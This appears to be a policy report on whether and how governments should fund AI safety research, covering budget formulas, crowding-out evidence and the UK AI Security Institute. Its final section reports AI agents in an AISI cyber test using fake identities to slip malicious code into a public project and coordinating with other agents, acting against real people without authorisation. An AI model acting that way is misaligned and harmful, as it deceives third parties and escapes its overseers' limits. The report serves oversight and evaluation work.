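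Irving was about to start Resolution when he wrote this, so he had an interest in the conclusion. His argument supports research outside companies, which donors can also fund. He gives separate reasons for doing some of it within government. At AISI he could take technical findings directly to senior officials. Within days of arriving, he was checking the wording of the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He reports many other cases in which research informed important policy choices, but most of them happened in private, so outsiders cannot check them.

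A public funder also gives researchers somewhere to apply besides the few large donors. Public money comes with its own political constraints, but politicians are unlikely to object to the same findings as donors who own shares in AI companies.

### Whether companies already have reasons to be careful

AI companies do not want to cause a disaster, and a model that behaves unpredictably is hard to sell. If they would do the necessary research anyway out of self-interest, public money would only save them the expense.

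Delaney and colleagues tested this idea by asking how each kind of safety research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Four kinds accounted for 69 of the 80 company papers in their sample: human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, and robustness (getting models to behave acceptably on unusual inputs). Companies have fairly good reasons to pursue all four, so the objection holds for a large part of the field. Robustness, for instance, lets them sell AI for hospitals and vehicles, where mistakes are expensive.

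Delaney and colleagues also identified three kinds of research they expected to progress slowly without outside support. In one, researchers build small AI systems with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to see whether safety techniques remove it. They call these systems "model organisms", after the mice that biologists study in place of people. A company that publishes such work may frighten the public and strengthen the case for regulation. It may also create evidence for a future lawsuit, because courts are more likely to find negligence when a company knew how its product could fail.

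Another neglected subject is how AI systems from different companies behave when they interact. If the interaction causes an accident, it may be impossible to tell whose system was at fault, so no single company has much to gain by preventing it. The companies would also have to test their systems together, which could require sharing trade secrets or raise concerns under competition law. The last neglected subject is "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI that would be easier to prove safe than today's models. This research could take many years, and the first results would probably be less capable than the products already on sale.

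This analysis dates from 2024, and commercial incentives do not explain everything. Anthropic pioneered model organisms despite the drawbacks. It also produced most of the interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues thought might reflect its own history and values more than any general incentive. They also predicted that companies would take up work on control if outsiders showed it was promising, and Irving's account of the new monitors suggests they were right. A public funder would need to repeat the analysis every year or two and stop paying for work that companies have taken over.

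Evaluations are an exception, because the public has an interest in funding them even though companies already do them. A developer that writes its own tests can make them too easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves the problem, since a company may prefer testers who have been lenient before. Financial auditors, whose clients pay them, have sometimes been lenient for similar reasons. A publicly funded tester has less reason to please the company, even if it still has to ask for access.

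Companies can also cooperate to protect their industry's reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. Trout recounts that they set up an industry body to police one another and spent years establishing its credibility. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for leaving safety to companies, but the operators acted only after an accident. If the first serious AI accident is a catastrophe, cooperation that begins afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

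### Speculative risks and present harms

Critics of spending on catastrophic risk can object that the worked example's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a guess about an event that has never happened, and that no experiment can confirm it. With £1 trillion at stake, even a reduction of one in 10,000 justifies the project, but no official could distinguish that from a reduction of one in a million. The same reasoning could justify almost any project, because it works for almost any guess.

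AI is already harming people in measurable ways. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that the field overlooks addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to machines. *Whose Safety?* (2026) discusses anti-Blackness in the age of AI safety. Suppose a programme against such harms reliably returns £3 for every £1 spent. The large country in the table gets back only £2 for every £1 it spends on the catastrophe project. A treasury that counts only its own citizens' losses should then choose the programme against present harms, unless it believes the catastrophe research would cut the risk by more than 0.15 points.

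AI safety also already receives substantial academic attention. *Brainrot* counts over 2,000 papers on the safety of generative AI at leading conferences in 2025, about 12% of all papers there, up from about 600 in 2022. However, the count is very broad. Its largest topic is information hazards (roughly, harm from what a model reveals), and many of the papers have little to do with catastrophe.

Other critics expect AI to transform society but object to how funders divide the money. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan extend this argument to research in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects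 will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and they call resilience (society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it) the most neglected.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, the public would still be exposed to other developers' models even if a few leading companies aligned theirs perfectly. A government could then protect people better by screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing software and preparing hospitals, since these measures help against any attacker using any model. Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new research organisation with this agenda, so they too have an interest in where funding goes. But their reasoning does not depend on catastrophe being unlikely.

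Supporters of public funding can accept much of this. Research on catastrophic risk includes biological and cyber defence, which have value even if no AI system ever escapes human control. Testing AI agents for failures that spread from one to another would also help prevent ordinary accidents. Officials can fund work on these subjects without deciding which side is right.

Uncertainty about the risk is also a reason to study it. In the Massachusetts trial, models gave novices little measurable help in a biology laboratory, which was evidence against an immediate danger from the models of mid-2025. A minister who doubts the warnings should want more trials like it, because they could show that large spending is unnecessary. Kapoor and colleagues doubt most forecasts of AI that automates AI research, but they take the possibility seriously and plan similar research on it.

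Supporters of public funding also argue that a catastrophe may come without the warnings that ordinary product failures give. Those failures produce complaints, lawsuits and lost sales, so companies and governments learn from them as they go along. But this process does not work for every present harm, since someone who loses a welfare payment because of a biased system is usually not the AI company's customer and cannot switch to a competitor. Such harms can need public research for the same economic reason that catastrophic ones do.

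The critics' argument is strongest against projects justified only by the size of the possible disaster. It is much weaker when researchers can specify how the harm would happen, what result would change their minds, and how the work would help if the worst fears proved wrong.

### Whether public money displaces private money

Crowding out occurs when public money replaces money that donors and companies would have spent anyway. A £100 million public programme adds nothing to total funding if they respond by cutting their own spending by £100 million. Economists have studied this in other fields of research, where they have decades of data.

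It is hard to tell whether public money causes private research to increase, because governments often support industries that are already growing, where private research would have increased anyway. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, addressed this by studying military budgets, which rise and fall with wars and changes of government more than with the prospects of any one industry. When a country increases its defence research, aerospace companies receive much more money and textile companies hardly any. The economists used this difference to predict how much public money each industry would receive, then examined how private spending changed.

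Moretti and colleagues estimated how public research money affects private research spending, using data on 26 industries across the rich countries of the OECD over 23 years, and on individual French companies between 1980 and 2015. A 10% increase in public research money led companies to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. In American aerospace, about $3 billion of defence research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.9 billion of additional private research, or roughly 64 cents for every public dollar. Private research in the same industry increased in other countries too. They published the final version of the study in a leading economics journal in 2025.

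Donors matter more than companies in funding independent AI safety research, so a study of American universities may be a closer comparison. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) followed 3,460 academic departments or their equivalents at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014. When federal funding rose by 1%, funding from nonprofits rose by 0.411% and funding from industry by 0.468%. These results suggest that public money attracts private money, though the sums are small. The federal government paid for 63% of university research, while nonprofits and industry each paid for 5% to 6%. At those average shares, an extra federal dollar is associated with about four cents from nonprofits and four from industry.

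Lanahan and colleagues do not claim to have shown that federal money caused the increase. A promising discovery could attract every kind of funder at once, and their models also failed one of the standard statistical checks. The results give little sign that private funders withdraw when government funding becomes available, but the same results are weak evidence that a public grant will attract much new money.

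The best evidence for crowding out comes from medicine. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren examined applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. They partly relied on comparing scientists who only just won a grant with those who only just missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be very similar. A standard research grant led to about one additional publication over five years, an increase of only 7%. For young researchers on training fellowships, the increase was about 20%. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect was small partly because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

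If that is the explanation, the grants may still have increased research overall. When the government funds a strong applicant, a foundation that would have stepped in can support somebody else, and comparing winners with losers would miss that second project. But the finding is a warning for AI safety, where a well-known research group that a government turns down in 2026 has a good chance of getting money from a donor. The fellowship result suggests public money makes more difference to people at the start of their careers, who have fewer alternatives.

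The source of funding can also affect what researchers produce. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, linked grants at 22 American universities to census records and examined sudden, temporary cuts in federal funding for a researcher's narrow field. After the cuts, researchers published less and started fewer high-tech companies, but patented more. The publications that disappeared tended to be of higher quality. NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?* summarises an earlier paper by the same economists, which found that university research was also more likely to lead to a patent when private sponsors paid for it. Safety knowledge does most good when everyone can use it, so this difference is a reason to fund safety research publicly even where private money is available.

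None of these studies covers AI safety, so an official has to judge which of the conditions behind their findings apply to it. Moretti and colleagues explain that public money attracts private money when it covers large fixed costs, when the results help other organisations in the same field, or when good projects cannot raise money. The first two conditions clearly hold for shared computing and test equipment. Public money tends to displace private research when the necessary specialists are scarce and the government and private employers compete for them, as they broadly do for senior AI safety researchers in 2026.

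### Slow governments and scarce researchers

If a programme hires 50 researchers who would otherwise have done the same work at a nonprofit, it has spent public money without producing any more research. It may even do harm if it takes people from the teams that make frontier models safe before release. Ho and colleagues warned that their own proposal for an international safety project might not be worth diverting researchers from the leading companies.

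Governments also have trouble hiring. They rarely match what AI companies pay, and donors can now outbid them too, as the departures from AISI to Resolution showed. Irving says he left AISI for family reasons, so his case is weak evidence about pay. He still calls the AISI job his favourite so far and urges other experienced researchers to apply. A government can also fund universities and nonprofits, which are free to set their own salaries. It can pay to train more researchers, which would relieve the shortage over several years, but people who start training in 2026 will help little with the models of 2027.

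Slow grants are a serious problem in a field where the models change every year, but funders have some control over how quickly they award money. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) used "fast grants", calling for projects, selecting them and paying out quickly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the NSF responded faster than the National Institutes of Health. The institute also recommends trying "golden tickets", which would give unusual ideas a better chance by letting a single reviewer put a project forward for funding when the others disagree.

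Irving reports that bureaucratic friction at AISI has fallen in many ways, because officials who see good results allow more freedom the next time. Other governments might not manage the same, since this is only one institute. A government that cannot hire quickly or approve grants within months should avoid work that depends on the latest models and fund subjects where delay does less damage.

### Where the case is strongest

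The case for public money is strongest for independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for defences against biological and cyber attacks. A developer has an interest in passing its own tests, and some of the most important tests need secret information that donors and nonprofits cannot get. DNA screening and software repair protect people who never bought an AI product, whichever model an attacker uses. They also appeal to critics such as Kapoor and colleagues, so governments can decide to fund them without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

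The case for public funding is also strong for model organisms and for the study of how AI systems interact, because companies have specific reasons to avoid both. Outside researchers can do much of this work on smaller models, and newcomers can learn by doing it, so the government need not compete for the same few senior people. Donors could also pay for this work, so officials should first check whether they already do.

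Safety by design fits the economic argument almost perfectly, since it is expensive, slow and useful to everyone if it succeeds, but it may never succeed. The most theoretical part of the field, agent foundations, tries to define ideas such as "agency" mathematically. *Whose Safety?* reports that it fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The 2020 figure may be based on very few papers, and the fall does not prove that funders made a mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had championed this work, moved away from it because it doubted results would come in time. A government that pays for such research should expect most projects to fail.

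The case for publicly funding interpretability research is weaker, because companies already do a lot of it, though universities can add independent work at modest cost. The case is weakest for research that makes today's products more reliable, such as refining human feedback or stopping chatbots from inventing facts. Companies can charge customers for those improvements, so public money would mostly pay for work they would do anyway.

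## How much to spend

Economists would set a government's budget for research on catastrophic AI risk much like its budget for flood defences. They would keep increasing spending as long as another pound prevents more than a pound of expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that it happens.

### A formula for the budget

Let V be the value at stake, p the chance of losing it without the research, and k the rate at which research lowers that chance. Suppose that spending s leaves the chance at p·exp(−ks). Each extra billion then removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains, so the first billion does the most good. The total cost to society is the money spent plus the expected loss that remains:

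s + V·p·exp(−ks)

This total is lowest when one more pound of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one pound, or kpV·exp(−ks) = 1. Solving for s gives the best budget:

s = ln(kpV)/k

The result holds whenever kpV exceeds 1. Otherwise even the first pound spent prevents at most a pound of expected loss, and the best budget is zero.

Suppose V is £10 trillion and k is 0.5 per £ billion, so that each billion cuts the remaining chance by 39%.

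| Chance without research (p) | Expected loss without research | kpV | Best budget | Chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £100bn | 50 | £7.8bn | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | £10bn | 5 | £3.2bn | 0.02% |
| 0.02% | £2bn | 1 | Nothing | 0.02% |

The last column never changes because 0.02% is the point at which further spending stops paying for itself.

The formula gives a single total for all funders over the whole period of danger. A finance ministry would subtract what donors and companies will spend, and it might count only its own citizens' losses. In that case, with a 1% chance of disaster, a country that bears 20% of the loss would want total spending of £4.6 billion, one that bears 4% would want £1.4 billion, and one that bears 1% would want none.

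### Why k matters more than the odds of disaster

Experts' estimates of p differ enormously, but the budget grows only with the logarithm of p. Making p ten times larger adds £4.6 billion, whether it rises from 0.1% to 1% or from 1% to 10%. Making V ten times larger also adds £4.6 billion.

Underestimating p costs society more than overestimating it. If the true chance is 1% and a government plans for 0.1%, it saves £4.6 billion on research but leaves an extra £18 billion of expected loss, so society is about £13 billion worse off. If the true chance is 0.1% and the government plans for 1%, society is only about £3 billion worse off. A government that trusts its value of k therefore has a reason to plan for the higher risk.

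It has little reason to trust its value of k. The next table keeps the chance at 1% and changes only how well research works.

| k per £ billion | Cost of halving the risk | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | £69bn | Nothing |
| 0.02 | £35bn | £35bn |
| 0.1 | £6.9bn | £23bn |
| 0.5 | £1.4bn | £7.8bn |
| 5 | £0.14bn | £1.2bn |

Two officials could want a small budget for opposite reasons. One might think that no research will work, while the other thinks that a little money is enough. Officials between these views, who think research works but is expensive, would want the largest budgets.

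Recommended spending under this formula never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, or £37 billion here, whatever the value of k. In 2002, Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for spending on information security, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The ceiling holds under fairly broad assumptions about how spending reduces risk. Officials can use it to reject excessive proposals even if they don't know k.

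Nobody has measured k, because that would require observing how far the chance of a catastrophe fell after a known amount of spending, and nobody can observe that chance. Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as how much expert effort it takes to break a model's safeguards, but they cannot convert these into a change in p without guessing. The value of 0.5 is probably generous, since it implies that the money private funders expected to commit in 2026 would be enough to halve the danger.

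Economists who build more elaborate models have the same difficulty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and examines what a regulator can promise before learning it.

### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies a similar curve to the risk that AI kills everyone. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones also points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

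In Jones's baseline case, AI poses a one-off 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Research can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, he finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

Halving the initial risk lowers the budget to 8.3% of GDP, and giving some weight to one future generation raises it to 29.5%. Jones also varied the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. The budget falls to 7.2% when that share is one-fifth and to 12.5% when it is four-fifths, so spending is again highest when research is moderately effective.

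Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the main inputs, including an initial risk from zero to 2%. The simulations justified spending 8.1% of GDP on average. About 65% of the runs justified at least 1%, but 33% justified none, because the risk was very small or research did little to reduce it. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones put the sensible minimum at 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

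These sums are far larger than those in the worked example, and the value of life explains little of the gap. At $10 million each, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth about 250 times the £10 trillion used above. Using that value in the formula, with k still at 0.5, raises the budget from £7.8 billion to only about £19 billion. Jones reaches trillions of dollars by assuming that research is thousands of times less effective than in the example.

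The baseline answer also fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to arise because the March 2025 version of the model counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of cost are counted, the best budget in the baseline case is zero, and zero becomes a much more common result in the simulations.

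This problem does not affect the valuation of lives, which an official can use without the rest of the model. Spending 1% of American GDP for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion, and would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by 0.09 percentage points. A $100 million programme would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by about one in 34 million. Present budgets could therefore be much too small even if research is very inefficient, but working out what percentage of GDP to spend requires a value for k.

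### The criticism

In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly, but doubts that governments value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, which also threaten everyone at once. By a generous count, the United States has committed about $3 billion to finding and deflecting them. Chevalier guesses that this has halved the risk, which implies that the government valued an American life at about $750,000. At that value, spending 1% of GDP on AI risk for ten years would be justified only if it lowered the risk by at least 1.2 percentage points, which is more than Jones's entire baseline risk.

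The asteroid figure is good evidence of what governments are willing to spend, but weak evidence of what they should spend. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, so voters had not demanded a small budget. Chevalier suspects that the public finds it hard to judge low-probability risks, and notes that most countries spend little or nothing on asteroid defence while America and Europe pay for it. The same could easily happen with AI.

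In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but finds the pandemic a poor comparison, since COVID-19 caused identifiable deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined. With AI, it is unclear what the money would buy. Many proposed safety measures would also slow AI development, so their cost includes the benefits people would lose. Lashkari adds that the wording of questions can bias surveys of experts, which are one of Jones's reasons for taking the risk seriously.

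A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, raises the issue of opportunity cost. Some health charities save a life for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the value per life that Jones uses. This objection is serious for a donor who can spend anywhere, but it matters less to a ministry that is choosing among domestic safety measures and already values each life saved at millions of dollars.

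Jones's calculation is sometimes compared with one in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which found that a planner who put the risk near the bottom of experts' estimates would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it. But that figure is a limit on what complete safety would be worth, and no research programme can provide complete safety.

### What governments spend now

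Actual public budgets are tiny by comparison. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to hold AISI's budget at £60 million a year until 2030, slightly below the £66 million of 2025/26, to "maintain current operations". A year later, in October 2026, the government added £120 million for AISI and £165 million for biosecurity (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the extra money for AISI covers the same four years as the earlier plan, it raises the institute's budget by half.

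The American equivalent, CAISI, had about $11 million in fiscal 2026. The administration asked for $28 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The request covers tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also work to speed up AI innovation and promote American AI abroad, so not all of it would go to research on catastrophic risk.

Congress has considered a bill to authorise $20 million a year for a federal AI security centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that Congress had not settled the 2027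 budget in early December and that temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December.

The US government is putting much more money into using AI. In July 2026 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money comes from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding is set to fall. Much of the $5 billion may therefore be existing money redirected to AI.

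| Spending | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | £60m a year to 2029/30 | The whole institute, before the October 2026 increase |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative (Britain) | £165m | £100m for a laboratory, £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures; excludes up to £200m in model credits from companies |
| CAISI (United States) | about $11m in fiscal 2026 | The whole centre, including work unrelated to catastrophe |
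| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | The sum in Canada's 2024 budget |
| UK Research and Innovation | £1.6bn over four years | Funding aimed directly at AI, mostly unrelated to catastrophe |
| Genesis Mission (United States) | over $5bn | AI for science: research awards, datasets and facilities |
| All AI investment in the United States | about 1% of GDP | Lashkari's estimate; includes investment to serve customers |

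The research council's figure comes from *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The table understates public spending on catastrophic risk because it leaves out government grants for outside researchers, classified work and regulators' safety staff. Even if actual spending were ten times higher than the table shows, it would still be less than investment in AI as a whole. In the United States, that investment is roughly as large as Jones's minimum for safety and about 28,000 times CAISI's budget.

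Comparisons like this also go out of date quickly. A New York Times column, reprinted by DT Next as *Future-proofing*, put global spending on existential risk from AI at a little over $100 million in 2024, or 0.03% of Jones's minimum. Coefficient Giving alone reports more than that for the year, so the estimate was too low or used a narrower definition. The total private spending expected for 2026 is about 0.6% of the minimum.

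### How fast a budget can grow

The formula treats £7.8 billion as equally useful whether a government spends it in one year or ten, but in practice the money has to pay for people's time. If a researcher costs £500,000 a year including computing, £7.8 billion would employ 15,600 people for one year or 1,560 for ten. MATS trains only around 100 people at a time, so a government that tried to spend the whole sum in a year would mostly bid up the salaries of people already doing the work.

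Rules can limit hiring as much as the shortage does. The CAISI bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, so a larger budget might not bring a larger team. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too.

Computing power is scarce for a different reason. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its chips between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In the reference case, safety gets 5% of the chips. The company has already committed its stock of chips, so safety can get more only if customers or capability research get less, and a public grant does not change that. An outside laboratory can rent computing power elsewhere, but it competes with the same companies for it. AI systems that can do research would ease the shortage of people but worsen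 the shortage of computing power.

In Gan's model, a given amount of safety computing also generally does more good near the start, because safety knowledge acquired early reduces every later danger. In one scenario, diverting extra computing from customers to safety, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. Gan presents such numbers as the results of assumed risks, not as estimates. Still, a government that waits until the field can comfortably absorb the money may miss the best time to spend it.

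Governments could spend first in fields that already have trained people. Biology and computer security have large workforces, and the Genesis Mission suggests how many applicants an established field can supply: it selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Funding for alignment could grow more gradually, with the early money going to training and computing so that the field can use more later. Advance commitments also help, because a university will not create a permanent post based on a one-year grant.

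The quality of projects should fall as the budget grows, because a sensible funder pays for the best ones first. As quality falls, so does k in the formula. An extra pound is worth spending only if k multiplied by the remaining expected loss is greater than 1. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing £10 trillion, and the field has £2 billion of good projects with a k of 0.5. Funding them all reduces the expected loss from £100 billion to £37 billion. If the next-best projects have a k of 0.05, another pound still reduces the expected loss by £1.84. If their k is 0.02, it reduces the loss by only 74 pence, so the government should stop.

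Funders cannot calculate these values, but they can look at the projects they reject. In the 2026 round of small grants, reviewers endorsed nearly three times as many projects as received money, so the funder could have spent more without lowering its standards. When reviewers would not want even the best rejected projects funded at any budget, more money will not help until the field has more people or better ideas.

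## Setting up a research institute inside government

After setting a budget, a government has to decide who will do the research. In 2023 Britain created the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first state-backed body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. AISI has since faced nearly every choice that another country would face in setting up a similar institute, and has had to revisit some of its decisions.

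AISI began in April 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and became an institute that November, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed that sum as covering the years to 2030. By 2025/26 AISI was receiving money fast enough to use up the original £100 million in about 18 months, and in October 2026 the Treasury added another £120 million.

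### Remit

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out three tasks for the institute: to test new types of AI and learn what each model could do, to carry out fundamental research on keeping people safe, and to share the results with the world. Araujo and colleagues think this narrow focus makes sense because existing agencies can deal with AI in the sectors they oversee, but frontier models change so fast that a government needs a dedicated body to keep up with them. Critics told them that such institutes neglect fairness and bias, and may duplicate the work of bodies that write technical standards.

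On 14 February 2025 the UK government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would stop working on bias and free speech and would instead concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It interpreted the partnership as a move towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' weaknesses could endanger national security.

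The critics are right that the emphasis moved, and people harmed by biased systems lost a potential ally. The shift affected research on catastrophic risk much less. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment, control and AI systems that evade human control among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse, and it still studied how AI influences people's views.

The institute's remit has since expanded towards standards. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the United Nations to work towards standards for the most capable AI systems. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the AI Security Institute (AISI) will help developers agree on good practice, which could later inform formal standards. Part of the £120 million is for this work. The work may suit an institute that knows the models well, but it takes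 researchers' time and brings AISI closer to the overlap with standards bodies that critics had warned about.

### Place in government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) started inside DSIT, the science ministry. Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, soon after taking office. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, digital services went to the culture department, and AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister's work.

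The move put AISI's researchers closer to the prime minister, who would have to act on an alarming result. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was already the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, which has a different job from the taskforce of 2023. One of the new taskforce's aims is to find opportunities for growth, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

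But the break-up of DSIT also separated AISI from the ministers responsible for science, who oversee most of the universities' research money. The Institute for Government thought DSIT had been "a department that made sense". An institute so near the centre of government is also more exposed when a prime minister changes priorities or wants good news about AI.

### Pay, hiring and the loss of senior staff

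The AI Security Institute narrows the gap with private-sector pay by adding a "technical talent allowance" to base salary, which saves the government from rewriting its pay scales. However, according to its careers page, the institute's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary only. For a researcher earning £140,000, half of it as an allowance, the institute would pay about £20,000 a year into the pension, compared with about £41,000 if the whole sum were base salary.

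AISI has loosened the hiring rules too. Candidates for technical jobs take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, and they don't have to answer in the rigid format that civil service panels often expect. The institute can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs, but its other staff must meet the usual nationality rules.

Security vetting is harder to loosen. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, so a researcher who has just arrived from California can start work on alignment. But they may be unable to see secret information, and access to it is one of the main reasons for doing research inside government.

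Some people join the institute for reasons other than pay. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says that safety research at an AI company also speeds up AI. He thought the benefits often outweighed this, but he was still uneasy about it. He asked many people whether he should move from Google DeepMind to the institute, and all but one thought he should.

Keeping senior people has been difficult. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported. By late 2026 AISI's careers page listed Irving as a former chief scientist and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as a former research director. In mid-2026 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director.

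The evidence is mixed on whether such departures show that government cannot hold on to talent, as critics believe. Irving left for family reasons, and Rajkumar gave no reason publicly. AISI still had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, up from a few dozen researchers in 2024, so it has been able to recruit. Departures do harm when several experienced people in one subject leave at once, as when members of the alignment team left for Resolution. A new institute should probably expect its senior researchers to stay for two or three years, and give each of them a deputy who could take over.

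### Access to unreleased models

AISI has no legal powers, so it can test models before release only because companies have agreed to let it. Some companies also tell AISI how they develop their systems. In autumn 2026, this voluntary access allowed AISI to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, with some of the models' protections switched off.

The institute also has to decide which models to ask for, and when. In an early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that the amount of computing used in training can help identify models worth testing but could miss some dangerous ones. It said a better system would test models at intervals throughout their life cycle. A test before release, for example, would have missed the prototype responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. By October, AISI was warning that risks now appear earlier,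 during development.

Even an institute with agreed access to a model can have too little time to test it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid releases and the rising cost of computing are making it harder for researchers to evaluate frontier models.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Ros Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation increase. The institute says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. This restraint has a good argument behind it, since companies may share more with an institute that cannot fine them. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill also has a reason to avoid offending them, and Araujo and colleagues report a concern that closeness to industry could affect the institute's impartiality.

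AISI's published results are some evidence against that worry, because several of them embarrassed the companies that had given it access. They don't settle the matter, because outsiders do not know which tests the companies refused or whether AISI held back from asking for others. If a major developer stopped cooperating, AISI could complain to ministers but could not force the developer to provide its model.

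### Computing power and security

AISI has priority access to Britain's public research computers through a programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other scientists. They may have to wait when AISI needs the machines. Public computers are useful for training small models and studying models that anyone can download, but they cannot replace access to commercial frontier models, which normally run on computers that the developer controls.

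Security has been harder for AISI than it expected. On 28 July 2026 the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It had set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, deliberately allowed them to use the internet, and switched off the filters that normally block malicious behaviour. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

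AISI counted 19 such actions and traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers cannot tell from these totals which model is more dangerous without knowing how many runs each had. One agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. Another left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some of those agents found the messages and used what it had left behind. AISI believed that the actions caused no real harm, but it could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

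The institute's own decisions had contributed. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, and no system monitored the runs as they happened. The challenge was also close to impossible, which may have led the agents to try stranger methods.

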